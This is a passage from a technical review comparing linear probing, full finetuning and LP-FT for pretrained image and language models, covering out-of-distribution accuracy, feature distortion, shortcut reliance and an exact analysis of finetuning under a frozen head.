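| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The individual OOD results vary a great deal. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-TP in the next table are methods of pretraining on unlabelled images.

| Finetuning data and OOD test | Pretraining | Full finetuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3% | 82.7% |
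| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | MoCo-v2 | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of each class | MoCo-v2 | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each animal | MoCo-v2 | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Satellite images, other continents | MoCo-TP | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| DomainNet sketches, tested on photos, paintings and clip art | CLIP | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNetV2 | CLIP | 71.5% | 69.7% |
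| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-R | CLIP | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-A | CLIP | 27.8% | 45.7% |

Linear probing does better on eight of the ten, but its average lead of 6.9 points comes mostly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where the models start from CLIP and the lead is between 18 and 24 points. The median lead is 4.5 points. DomainNet is also a poor example of a trade-off, because full finetuning did worse than linear probing on ID data too (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, with about 20,000 images, may have been too small.

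Better ID accuracy does not fully explain LP-FT's advantage over full finetuning. Among CIFAR-10 models with the same ID accuracy of 97.2%, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full finetuning scored 81.8%.

We can learn little from these averages about reliance on simple features such as colour, which accuracy on shuffled paired images tests more directly. Of the datasets averaged, Living-17 comes closest to testing it. Its training images of bears include black bears and sloth bears, while its OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. A classifier that relied on dark fur would do badly on the OOD images, but so would one that had lost other useful features.

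### How far the features move

To test the proposed mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured how far finetuning moved each image's features. On Living-17, full finetuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009, roughly 17 to 19 times less.

ID features moved more than OOD features, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small. In the linear model, features outside the training span do not move, whereas here the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones. On the satellite images, full finetuning moved the OOD features more than the ID features (0.056 compared with 0.049). The reduction in feature movement under LP-FT is much more consistent than the ID–OOD difference. Across the five datasets measured, ID features moved about 9 to 1,000 times less under LP-FT than under full finetuning.

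They also checked whether full finetuning had simply run too long. They chose its learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, which nobody could do in practice, and chose linear probing's weight penalty the same way. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for full finetuning and 67.1% for linear probing, so most of the gap remained. The order reversed on the satellite images, where full finetuning led 40.2% to 37.1%.

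### When full finetuning does better

The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift, and relaxing either assumption can reverse the result. A checkpoint from MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the pretraining method, was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Full finetuning improved this checkpoint's features more than it harmed them, and it beat linear probing on Living-17 both ID (96% to 92%) and OOD (71% to 66%).

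CIFAR-10.1 tests the other assumption. Its makers collected it by nearly the same procedure as CIFAR-10, so there is hardly any shift. Full finetuning wins by almost ten points here, and LP-FT does slightly better, at 93.5%.

A result by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, may have a similar explanation. They finetuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images, on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Of seven finetuning methods, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, averaging 61%, and full finetuning the highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on DomainNet with CLIP, but they had warned that pretraining on ImageNet alone gives weak features for DomainNet, and that full finetuning might then do better. ImageNet-21k is much larger than the usual ImageNet,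 but it still consists of labelled photographs, whereas CLIP's training images included many drawings.

The theory gives no threshold for "good features" that one can check beforehand. If we judge features by whether linear probing wins, the theory can fit any result. The comparison of MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v2 avoids this problem because it ranks the two checkpoints by ImageNet accuracy.

On recordings of brain activity, the effect of full finetuning can depend heavily on the backbone. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full finetuning with a frozen probe under 109 conditions. Full finetuning did worse in 28 of them. One model, EEGPT, lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, and on one dataset it fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. Another, CBraMod, gained in 19 of 25, with a mean improvement of 5.9 points. The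 paper attributes the losses to feature distortion because the largest ones occurred without the added input adapter, the other suspected cause. But it did not try LP-FT, which would have tested more directly whether the starting head caused the losses.

### Faster heads and other safeguards

If the problem is that the backbone changes before the head is trained, a head that learns faster should help. In the two-dimensional example, when the head's learning rate is ρ times that of the backbone, the conserved quantity becomes v²/ρ − b₁². Starting from 0.2 again, training ends with weights (1, 0.88) when the head learns ten times as fast as the backbone, and (1, 0.98) when it learns a hundred times as fast. As ρ grows, the head does nearly all of the fitting and the solution approaches that of linear probing.

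Kumar and colleagues tried a tenfold learning rate on Living-17, along with two other ways of protecting the features. One penalises the distance between the backbone's weights and their pretrained values. The other, side-tuning, freezes the pretrained backbone and adds a second, trainable network's features to the backbone's.

| Living-17 accuracy | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 92.4% | 58.2% |
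| Full finetuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Full finetuning, head learns 10 times as fast | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Full finetuning, penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Side-tuning | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| LP-FT | 97.8% | 82.6% |

All three improve on ordinary full finetuning OOD, as expected if distortion is part of the problem, but none matches LP-FT. The gap between LP-FT and linear probing is within the margin of error. With CLIP backbones on the same dataset, LP-FT does slightly worse OOD than linear probing (77.0% against 78.6% with a ResNet-50, and 86.1% against 87.6% with a vision transformer). Full finetuning scored 67.3% and 81.5%, respectively.

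### When the pretrained features are incomplete

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a case that Proposition 3.7 does not cover. In their model, the labels depend on several features learned in pretraining and one new feature, which must be learned in finetuning without damaging the old ones. The network has one hidden layer with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, so the network is no longer linear.

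Here, even with unlimited data, linear probing gives the old features weights that partly make up for the missing one, so it does not find the right head. Once full finetuning starts to learn the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features shift in the process. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT only delays distortion.

The experiment used 20 known features and one new one, with 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. The measure of distortion was the error that remained after refitting the head to the original pretraining task. LP-FT did well in the first epochs, but its test error then rose, and its final distortion was about as large as with full finetuning. Two methods kept the old features nearly intact and reached the lowest test error, though they needed many more epochs. One gave the head a much higher learning rate, and the other penalised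 distance from the pretrained weights in the hidden layer.

On Living-17, these same two methods did worse than LP-FT. One possible reason is that Boursier and Flammarion prove their result for a head that adapts infinitely faster than the backbone, not ten times faster. Another is that Kumar and colleagues used validation data to choose when to stop training, which would stop LP-FT before it deteriorated. The test data also differ. In the ReLU experiment they come from the same distribution as the training data, so the rising error reflects overfitting, not a distribution shift.

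Their theorem also shows that a network can learn from fewer examples if the old features survive. Under its assumptions, which include orthogonal features and a very small starting weight for the new feature, the number of finetuning examples needed is proportional to the input dimension d, regardless of how many features pretraining supplied. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of d times the number of features.

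Finetuning does not always damage pretrained features. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses a nonlinear network pretrained on detailed labels, whose neurons respond strongly to the true features and weakly to noise. In that setting, finetuning strengthens the neurons' responses to their features and degrades none of the features. This is consistent with the linear theory if the finetuning data contain these features, because the harm that theory predicts is in directions missing from the data.

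### The size of the head

The linear theory explains the success of LP-FT by the direction of the probed head. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, add a second reason, which is that the probed head is also large. They approximate finetuning by its first-order effect on the network's outputs, an approach known as the neural tangent kernel. For a network with starting head W₀, the change in the features of an input x is roughly

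η Σ K(x, xᵢ) W₀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly an update on example i affects the features of x, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. If the backbone is linear and x lies outside the training span, K is zero and the features stay put, as in the model of Kumar and colleagues.

Linear probing makes δᵢ smaller because the predictions are already better when full finetuning begins. Doubling the head W₀ doubles the feature change per step. The resulting change in the logits is the feature change multiplied by W₀ again, so it quadruples. The network therefore needs only half as much feature change to alter its predictions by a given amount.

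Heads grow a lot during linear probing, as the earlier account of gradient descent implies. In experiments with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, the length of the head on a small text-inference dataset rose from 0.78 to 31 during linear probing but stayed at 0.78 during full finetuning. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before the finetuning stage, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, in both LP-FT and ordinary full finetuning.

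A large head also makes the model overconfident. On the same dataset, the largest gap between predicted confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full finetuning. Dividing the logits by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, without changing any predicted class. The theory describes only the early part of training, when the network behaves almost linearly, and the experiments cover only language tasks.

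A model's features can hardly move during finetuning without the model benefiting from pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study linear networks in which each input coordinate has its own hidden weight and output weight. After pretraining, they reset all the output weights to a common size γ. Many weight vectors fit the finetuning data, and training in effect picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Coordinates that mattered in pretraining carry a smaller penalty, so the network tends to reuse them. But if γ is very large, the penalty is about the same for every coordinate. The hidden weights then barely change, yet the solution no longer depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

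A small initial scale in the earlier layers before pretraining worked best for tasks using a subset of the pretrained features. It let the network both reuse and refine its features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same scales affect generalisation in ResNets and small transformers. The result does not carry over directly to LP-FT, because they reset the head to a constant, whereas a probed head also points in a useful direction.

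### A test that contradicts the theory

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) provide the strongest evidence against feature distortion as a general explanation. In *Lipsum-FT*, they repeated the feature-movement measurement on CLIP vision transformers of three sizes. OOD features moved about as far as ID features on ImageNet, and further on DomainNet. LP-FT reduced the movement, as the theory predicts, but this did not improve OOD accuracy.

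They also compared different starting heads. CLIP includes a text model, which can turn class names in phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into head weights without training on labelled images. The table gives their results for the middle-sized model. Here the DomainNet training images are photographs, and the OOD images are paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches.

| Procedure | DomainNet ID | DomainNet OOD | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD |
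|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-derived head, no finetuning | 82.5% | 58.3% | 68.2% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 86.0% | 47.5% | 78.6% | 54.4% |
| Full finetuning from a zero head | 87.7% | 53.0% | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Full finetuning from the text-derived head | 88.5% | 54.7% | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| LP-FT | 86.7% | 46.0% | 82.1% | 53.3% |

LP-FT has the lowest OOD accuracy on both datasets. Full finetuning from a zero head, which the linear theory treats as a poor start, beats linear probing OOD for all three model sizes. The first two rows use identical features, so feature distortion cannot explain any of the difference between them. Replacing the text-derived head with a probed one still lowered OOD accuracy on DomainNet by 10.8 points. A head fitted to photographs gives weight to whatever separates the classes in photographs, as the earlier results on retrained heads suggest.

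The ImageNet results are hard to reconcile with those of Kumar and colleagues, who used the same size of CLIP model and the same four OOD tests. In their experiments, full finetuning averaged about 48% on the four tests and linear probing about 58%, whereas Nam and colleagues found linear probing one point behind. The training settings may explain much of this difference. Nam and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while the earlier experiments chose among rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Nam and colleagues also found that higher rates and longer training reduced OOD accuracy. If the settings do explain the difference, part of the damage once attributed to full finetuning itself came from finetuning too aggressively.

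The starting head clearly matters, which fits one part of the original argument. Of the three starting points for full finetuning, the text-derived head gave the best OOD accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues had suggested it as a starting head for CLIP. However, linear probing on ID data does not always provide a good starting head.

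## How strongly full finetuning and LP-FT rely on simple features

Trivedi and colleagues measured reliance on simple features directly by finetuning on their pairs of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs at all three levels of matching (95%, 99% and 100%).

They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, ran linear probing for 100 epochs and finetuning for 20, and averaged the results over three runs. The OOD tests used STL-10 photographs and either kept or shuffled the pairing between digits and photographs. A random digit matches its photograph one time in ten, so a model that used only the digit would score about 10% on the shuffled pairs.

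| Matching training pairs | Procedure | ID, pairing kept | OOD, pairing kept | OOD, digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | LP | 97.3% | 91.6% | 79.1% |
| 95% | Full finetuning | 98.7% | 98.1% | 60.2% |
| 95% | LP-FT | 99.0% | 97.9% | 84.2% |
| 99% | LP | 98.1% | 93.9% | 78.6% |
| 99% | Full finetuning | 99.2% | 99.3% | 36.3% |
| 99% | LP-FT | 98.4% | 94.8% | 78.1% |
| 100% | LP | 98.4% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
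| 100% | Full finetuning | 98.6% | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| 100% | LP-FT | 98.7% | 95.9% | 75.5% |

Full finetuning relied on the digit far more than LP or LP-FT did. Shuffling the digits lowered its performance by 38, 63 and 71 points at the three levels, compared with 12 to 18 points for LP and 14 to 20 for LP-FT.

This reliance can't be detected from ID accuracy. Full finetuning has the highest ID accuracy, 99%, and also the highest OOD accuracy when the pairing is kept. Replacing the photographs with STL-10 ones hardly changed its accuracy, as would be expected if the digit largely determined its predictions. The model that depends most on a shortcut can therefore score highest on an OOD test that keeps the shortcut in place.

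The paper's main table gives 36.3% for full finetuning on shuffled pairs at 99%, but a later chart gives 55.2%. With the higher value, full finetuning would still trail LP-FT by 23 points, but its decline between 95% and 99% would be much smaller.

At 100%, full finetuning scored only 27.0% on shuffled pairs, although a probe on the features it started with reached 77.0%. Shuffled accuracy alone cannot show whether finetuning damaged those features or the new head gave them too little weight.

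Pretraining still gave some protection. Networks trained from random weights scored 18.2%, 12.0% and 10.6% on the shuffled pairs, so at 100% they relied almost entirely on the digit. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a ResNet-18 classifying dogs and cats. The network depended on the shortcut when trained from random weights, but depended more on the true label when pretrained on ImageNet, which contains dogs and cats.

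### When changing the features helps

LP-FT starts from the linear-probed model, so comparing it with linear probing shows what the second stage adds. On shuffled pairs, LP-FT scored 5.1 points higher than linear probing at 95% correlation, but 0.5 points lower at 99% and 1.5 lower at 100%. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that moderate feature change helps if the probe is good and the correlation is not extreme.

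The mismatched training pairs probably explain the difference. If the training set uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, about 2,500 have the wrong digit when 95% of pairs match, 500 when 99% match and none when all match. A model that relies on the digit tends to misclassify these images, and the resulting high loss pushes the backbone towards better photograph features. When every pair matches, finetuning can reduce the remaining loss just as well by strengthening the digit features.

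Even at 95%, the second stage did not make the model less sensitive to the digit. Shuffling lowered LP-FT's score by 13.7 points and LP's by 12.5. LP-FT presumably scored higher on shuffled pairs because it had become better at recognising the photographs.

The losses at 99% and 100% are small for an average of three runs, but a later paper, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026), found the same pattern. It compared LP with LP-FT using CLIP and SigLIP 2, both pretrained on images and text. The tasks were Waterbirds and classifying people by gender when the training images mostly or always showed women in kitchens and men on construction sites.

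| Worst-group accuracy | LP, 95% match | LP-FT, 95% match | LP, 100% match | LP-FT, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 61.6% | 72.6% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 70.3% | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| Gender, CLIP | 23.4% | 54.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Gender, SigLIP 2 | 32.3% | 41.2% | 9.3% | 6.2% |

LP-FT did better in all four comparisons at 95% and slightly worse in all four at 100%. The differences at 100% are at most about 3 points, and some are within the variation between runs. Zaazou and Thomas did not include full finetuning from an untrained head, so their results provide no evidence about the largest gap in the digit experiment.

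Linear probing is not always robust. On Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, a probe on CLIP features scored 24.5%, while a head derived from text scored 51.3% on the same features. The probe in the digit experiment scored much higher, at 77.0%.

The backbones may explain this. A network pretrained on ImageNet photographs probably doesn't represent handwritten digits well, whereas CLIP represents backgrounds strongly. Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's features for a whole scene are close to the sum of its object and background features. After they trained the CLIP backbone to give an object the same features on any background, a probe reached 91.8% at 100% correlation.

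### How much change natural datasets need

Trivedi and colleagues also ran the three procedures on natural datasets. They measured feature change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks by calculating how similar each pair of images is in each network's features, then scoring how well the two patterns of similarity agree. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. Unlike the distance Kumar and colleagues used, CKA is unaffected by a rotation of all the features.

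In the table, "corrupted" refers to ID test images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and "attacked" to images altered by adversarial attacks.

| Dataset | Procedure | ID | OOD | Corrupted | Attacked | CKA with pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LP | 91.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full finetuning | 95.4% | 87.5% | 74.3% | 2.3% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 94.4% | 86.8% | 69.2% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
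| DomainNet | LP | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.2% | 17.7% | 1.00 |
| DomainNet | Full finetuning | 76.1% | 45.2% | 51.9% | 41.6% | 0.61 |
| DomainNet | LP-FT | 89.9% | 79.9% | 63.4% | 19.3% | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | LP | 95.2% | 81.2% | 70.1% | 23.5% | 1.00 |
| Living-17 | Full finetuning | 95.2% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 15.6% | 0.78 |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 96.4% | 82.6% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, full finetuning changed the features most and had the best accuracy in every column. It was also more accurate than LP-FT on a second set of corruptions (75.5% vs. 67.9%) and better at detecting images that belonged to none of the classes. The frozen features were not good enough for this task, since linear probing was four points less accurate than full finetuning even on ID data.

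Living-17 required much less change to the features, which is unsurprising because its images come from ImageNet, the backbone's pretraining data. LP-FT barely changed the features and still had the best ID and OOD accuracy. CKA measures how much the features changed, but not whether the changes favoured simple or complex features, so a low score is not in itself a sign of harm.

Changing the backbone can also reverse which finetuning method does better on the same dataset. With a larger ResNet-101 pretrained differently, using SimCLR, LP-FT beat full finetuning on the CIFAR-10 task's OOD test, 93.9% to 87.6%.

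The DomainNet comparison is seriously confounded because full finetuning used a learning rate of 0.0003, a thousand times larger than LP-FT's 0.0000003. LP-FT also froze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the backbone. LP-FT's small feature change therefore cannot be attributed entirely to its better starting head. Trivedi and colleagues say that LP-FT needed small learning rates and frozen normalisation to produce acceptable results, so a good head did not protect the features under every setting.

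The researchers suspect that full finetuning learned shortcuts on DomainNet, because it fitted the training data well but reached only 76.1% accuracy on new ID images. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered versions of each image, raised full finetuning's accuracy to 82.5% ID and 52.3% OOD. This improvement is consistent with both explanations, since altering the images could reduce overfitting or disrupt a shortcut.

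### Shortcuts in X-ray and language models

Full finetuning can also preserve a shortcut that a model already uses. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a chest X-ray classifier that responds to annotations in the corners of the images. The response comes from an attention head in the backbone, not from the classifier's final layer. Of 123 images that triggered the response before finetuning, 121 still did after 15 epochs of training on all layers. Over the whole test set, the share of images that triggered it rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that training does not discourage the response because the annotations help predict the labels in the finetuning data.

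Training fewer weights does not necessarily stop a model from relying on spurious features. *FiLoRA* (2026) compares full finetuning, LoRA (which trains only a small, low-rank update to the weights), and changing only the prompt. Under all three, predictions were unstable when the researchers removed the spurious features.

Editing the update after training may matter more. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted a language model's original weights from its finetuned weights, split the difference into components ordered by size, and discarded the smallest. On CivilComments, this narrowed the gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. LoRA updates of the same rank did not account for the effect. At least in these models, much of the shortcut response seems to come from small components of the update that contribute little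 to task accuracy.

The training objective may also affect how strongly a model relies on simple features. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary supervised finetuning with two methods that learn from preferences, and found that none was the most robust on every task. This comparison doesn't show the effect of training different layers.

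### Modifying the probe before finetuning

Since LP-FT usually stays close to its probe, a less biased probe might lead to a less biased final model. Trivedi and colleagues tried three ways of training a less biased probe. Let h be an image's features and p(h) the probabilities that the head predicts from them.

- Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the change δ to the features, no longer than ε, that alters the predictions most. It then adds a penalty proportional to KL(p(h), p(h + δ)), a measure of how much the probabilities changed.
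- Uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP) choose δ to make the predictions as uncertain as possible. This means maximising the entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c over the classes c. The head then trains on the altered features.
- The "soup" trains several sparse probes, each of which uses only some of the features, and averages their weights.

All three leave the backbone frozen during probing, so they add little computation. The researchers also tried applying VAT and UDP during finetuning, after an ordinary probe. The table gives accuracy on shuffled OOD pairs.

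| Procedure | 95% match | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| VAT while probing | 86.1% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| UDP while probing | 86.0% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Soup while probing | 86.7% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| VAT while finetuning | 85.1% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| UDP while finetuning | 83.6% | 77.8% | 74.2% |

The soup helped most, and its advantage grew as the shortcut became more reliable. The paper describes the gains over LP-FT as at least 2%, but VAT gained only 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 points.

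VAT and UDP both worked better during probing than during finetuning, where UDP did worse than no remedy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if the probed head relies on simple features, complex features may receive little gradient during finetuning, so a remedy applied at that stage comes too late. They did not test a remedy in both stages.

Their explanation of UDP is less convincing. They argue that UDP produces a maximum-margin head, which must use more complex features. But in the toy problem with five copies of one feature, the maximum-margin head put most of its weight on the copied feature.

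Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this preference is more general. They rewrite the squared length of the head, which the maximum-margin solution minimises, as

Σ v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k, and v_k is the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one. Weight on a high-variance direction costs less, so the head prefers such directions. Copying a feature is one way to create a high-variance direction.

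Whitening removes this preference by rescaling every direction to variance one and removing correlations before the head trains. In the toy problem, the five copies would then count as one, and the head would score examples by x₁ + x₂ instead of (5x₁ + x₂)/3. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening made probes more robust on standard benchmarks without using group labels. Whitening can magnify noise when there are about as many features as training examples, so they use an adjusted estimate of the variances. They tested probes on frozen features, so their experiments do not show whether the benefit would persist under full finetuning.

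The soup may work for a related reason. If its sparsity comes from a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, as is common, spreading a weight over many copies no longer reduces the penalty.

On natural images, the modified probes helped mainly on CIFAR-10, where finetuning changed the features most. They raised LP-FT's OOD accuracy from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%, and VAT raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4%. On Living-17 and DomainNet, OOD accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary LP-FT's. CKA scores were mostly similar with and without the modifications, so smaller feature changes do not explain the gains.

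### The importance of the starting head

Trivedi and colleagues did not test a frozen head, so their results cannot show what freezing it would do.

The results do suggest that the head's starting weights affect which features the model relies on afterwards. The gap between full finetuning and LP-FT on shuffled pairs is 24 points at 95% and 48 at 100%, though LP-FT also had extra training and the researchers tuned learning rates separately. The soup is cleaner evidence because it used the same finetuning learning rate as ordinary LP-FT and differed only in the probe. It scored 6.9 points higher at 100%.

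A starting head can have this effect because, in Tomihari and Sato's approximation, the signal that reaches the features is the prediction error multiplied by the head's weights. If the head gives a feature zero weight for every class, the backbone receives no signal to improve that feature. In LP-FT, the head can learn a nonzero weight for the feature, but this may hardly happen at a very small learning rate.

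Experiments that train the head and backbone on different data show how much each contributes to reliance on the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, finetuned pretrained networks on a clean version of each dataset, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it predicted the label almost perfectly. They then trained pairs of networks that shared some layers in parallel, so that one part of a network learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data.

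A ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds had an error on clean test images of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The results imply an error of about 7% when the backbone was trained on skewed data and the head on clean data. When the backbone was trained on clean data and the head on skewed data, the error was about 2%, so training the head on skewed data did little harm in that case.

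The same held broadly across three datasets and four architectures, though the weakest results came from CelebA. Pairing a skewed backbone with a clean head removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, while pairing a skewed head with a clean backbone removed over 99% in nine of twelve cases and at least 82% in the other three.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested freezing every block of layers except one, after training the head and then briefly training the whole network. Measures of how much each block contributed to the shortcut helped predict which blocks could be left unfrozen to reduce the error. These contributions varied with the dataset, architecture and optimiser, so Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing which layers to freeze separately for each dataset and architecture.

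## What changes when the head is frozen

With a frozen head, a network can fit new labels only by changing its features. The two small linear models below, one with a shared backbone and one with separate branches, illustrate the effects and can be solved exactly. They do not come from a published paper, but published theory confirms some of their results and corrects the rest.

### One backbone for all the features

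Take the two-layer model f(x) = vᵀBx again and hold the head v fixed. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, Y the list of labels, and w = Bᵀv the single weight vector to which the model is equivalent. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the backbone changes at the rate

dB/dt = −2v(Xw − Y)ᵀX

Transposing both sides and multiplying by v gives the rate for w:

dw/dt = −2‖v‖² Xᵀ(Xw − Y)

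Apart from the factor ‖v‖², this is the equation for ordinary linear regression. The head affects only the speed of training, through its size, and the starting point, w₀ = B₀ᵀv.

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0. With a frozen head, the model's output along u therefore stays at vᵀB₀u throughout training, and any error in it is permanent. Full finetuning can still change that output by updating the head.

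In the earlier two-dimensional example, the pretrained feature is (0.707, 0.707), the true weights are (1, 1), and the training data cover only the first axis. Freezing the head at 0.2 gives starting weights of (0.14, 0.14). Training corrects only the first weight, and the backbone's first entry has to grow from 0.707 to 5 to make up for the small head. The model ends at (1, 0.14), which is worse than the (1, 0.63) that full finetuning reaches. If the head is instead frozen at its probed value of 1.414, the model already fits the training example and stays at (1, 1).

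Freezing a random head prevents the partial correction that full finetuning makes as its head grows. Training is also 50 times slower than with the probed head, because the speed depends on the square of the head's size.

With the head frozen, the final error has an exact formula, whereas Kumar and colleagues had no closed form for full finetuning. If the labels are exactly w⋆ᵀx, the error left in w is the part of B₀ᵀv − w⋆ that lies in directions absent from the training data. When v is the probed head, linear probing leaves this same error, plus any error it makes in directions the training data do cover. Finetuning below the frozen head removes that additional error, so in this model it cannot do worse than the probe on test inputs that vary equally and independently in every direction. Noisy labels would weaken this guarantee, since the backbone would fit the noise too.

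The features themselves change by

(B − B₀)x = v · (w − w₀)ᵀx / ‖v‖²

As in Tomihari and Sato's analysis, features need to change less when the head's weights are larger. Each feature also changes in proportion to its own weight in the head, which matters when some features are meant to represent colour and others shape.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, give equations that confirm this picture, although they do not single out frozen heads. They study a linear network with one hidden neuron, whose two layers can learn at different rates. The network's kernel, which measures how an update on one example changes the output on another, is the sum of two terms:

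- one proportional to the backbone's learning rate and the square of the head weight;
- one proportional to the head's learning rate.

Setting the head's learning rate to zero removes the second term and leaves a kernel that never changes. Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel stays nearly constant and "rich" when it changes along with the features. *From Lazy to Rich* describes the same contrast in learning curves. When the two layers are balanced, a linear network learns in S-shaped steps, with the most salient features first. As the layers become less balanced, the curves become exponential, like those of a single-layer network.

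### Separate branches for the simple and the complex feature

The shared backbone can combine its inputs freely. Suppose instead that each feature has its own branch, with one backbone weight a and one head weight v:

f(x) = v_s a_s x_s + v_c a_c x_c

The label y is +1 or −1, the simple input is x_s = 2y, and the complex input is x_c = y. Both inputs predict the label perfectly, and x_s is "simple" only in the sense that its larger values make it faster to learn. Each backbone weight starts equal to its head weight.

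Let g = 1 − y·f(x) be the amount by which the output falls short of the label. With the head frozen, the backbone weights change at the rates

da_s/dt = 4v_s g and da_c/dt = 2v_c g

Writing G for twice the total of g over time, the solutions are

a_s = v_s(1 + 2G) and a_c = v_c(1 + G)

When both layers train, the head weights follow the same equations as the other layer's weights, with a and v swapped. The two weights in each branch stay equal and grow exponentially, by a factor of e^(2G) in the simple branch and e^G in the complex one. Whether or not the head is frozen, training ends when 2v_s a_s + v_c a_c = 1.

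With both head weights at 0.1 and the head frozen, this happens at G = 19.4. The complex feature then supplies 0.01 × 20.4 = 0.204 of the output, or about 20%, compared with 7% when both layers train. The next table gives the complex feature's share of the final output for several starting heads.

| Starting head weights (simple, complex) | Both layers train | Head frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 7% | 20% |
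| 0.01, 0.01 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.05, 0.2 | 43% | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Training both layers lets the head and backbone weights speed up each other's growth, which favours the simple feature. Freezing the head prevents this but also preserves the existing split between the features. So if the head already favours the simple feature, the complex one gets under 2% whether or not the head is frozen.

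The difference can change the predicted class. Suppose the simple feature points to the wrong class in a test example. Starting from head weights of 0.05 and 0.2, the model with the frozen head gives the correct class a score of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The model with both layers trained gives it 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, so it predicts the wrong class.

A short formula explains the frozen column. Let w_j = v_j a_j be the overall weight of branch j. Among all the solutions that fit the training data, training with a frozen head reaches the one with the smallest value of

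Σ (w_j − w_j(0))² / v_j²

A small change in a branch with a large head weight has a large effect on the output, so each branch gains output in proportion to (v_j x_j)². With head weights of 0.05 for the simple feature and 0.2 for the complex one, the gains are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.04, so the complex feature accounts for about 80% of the total gain.

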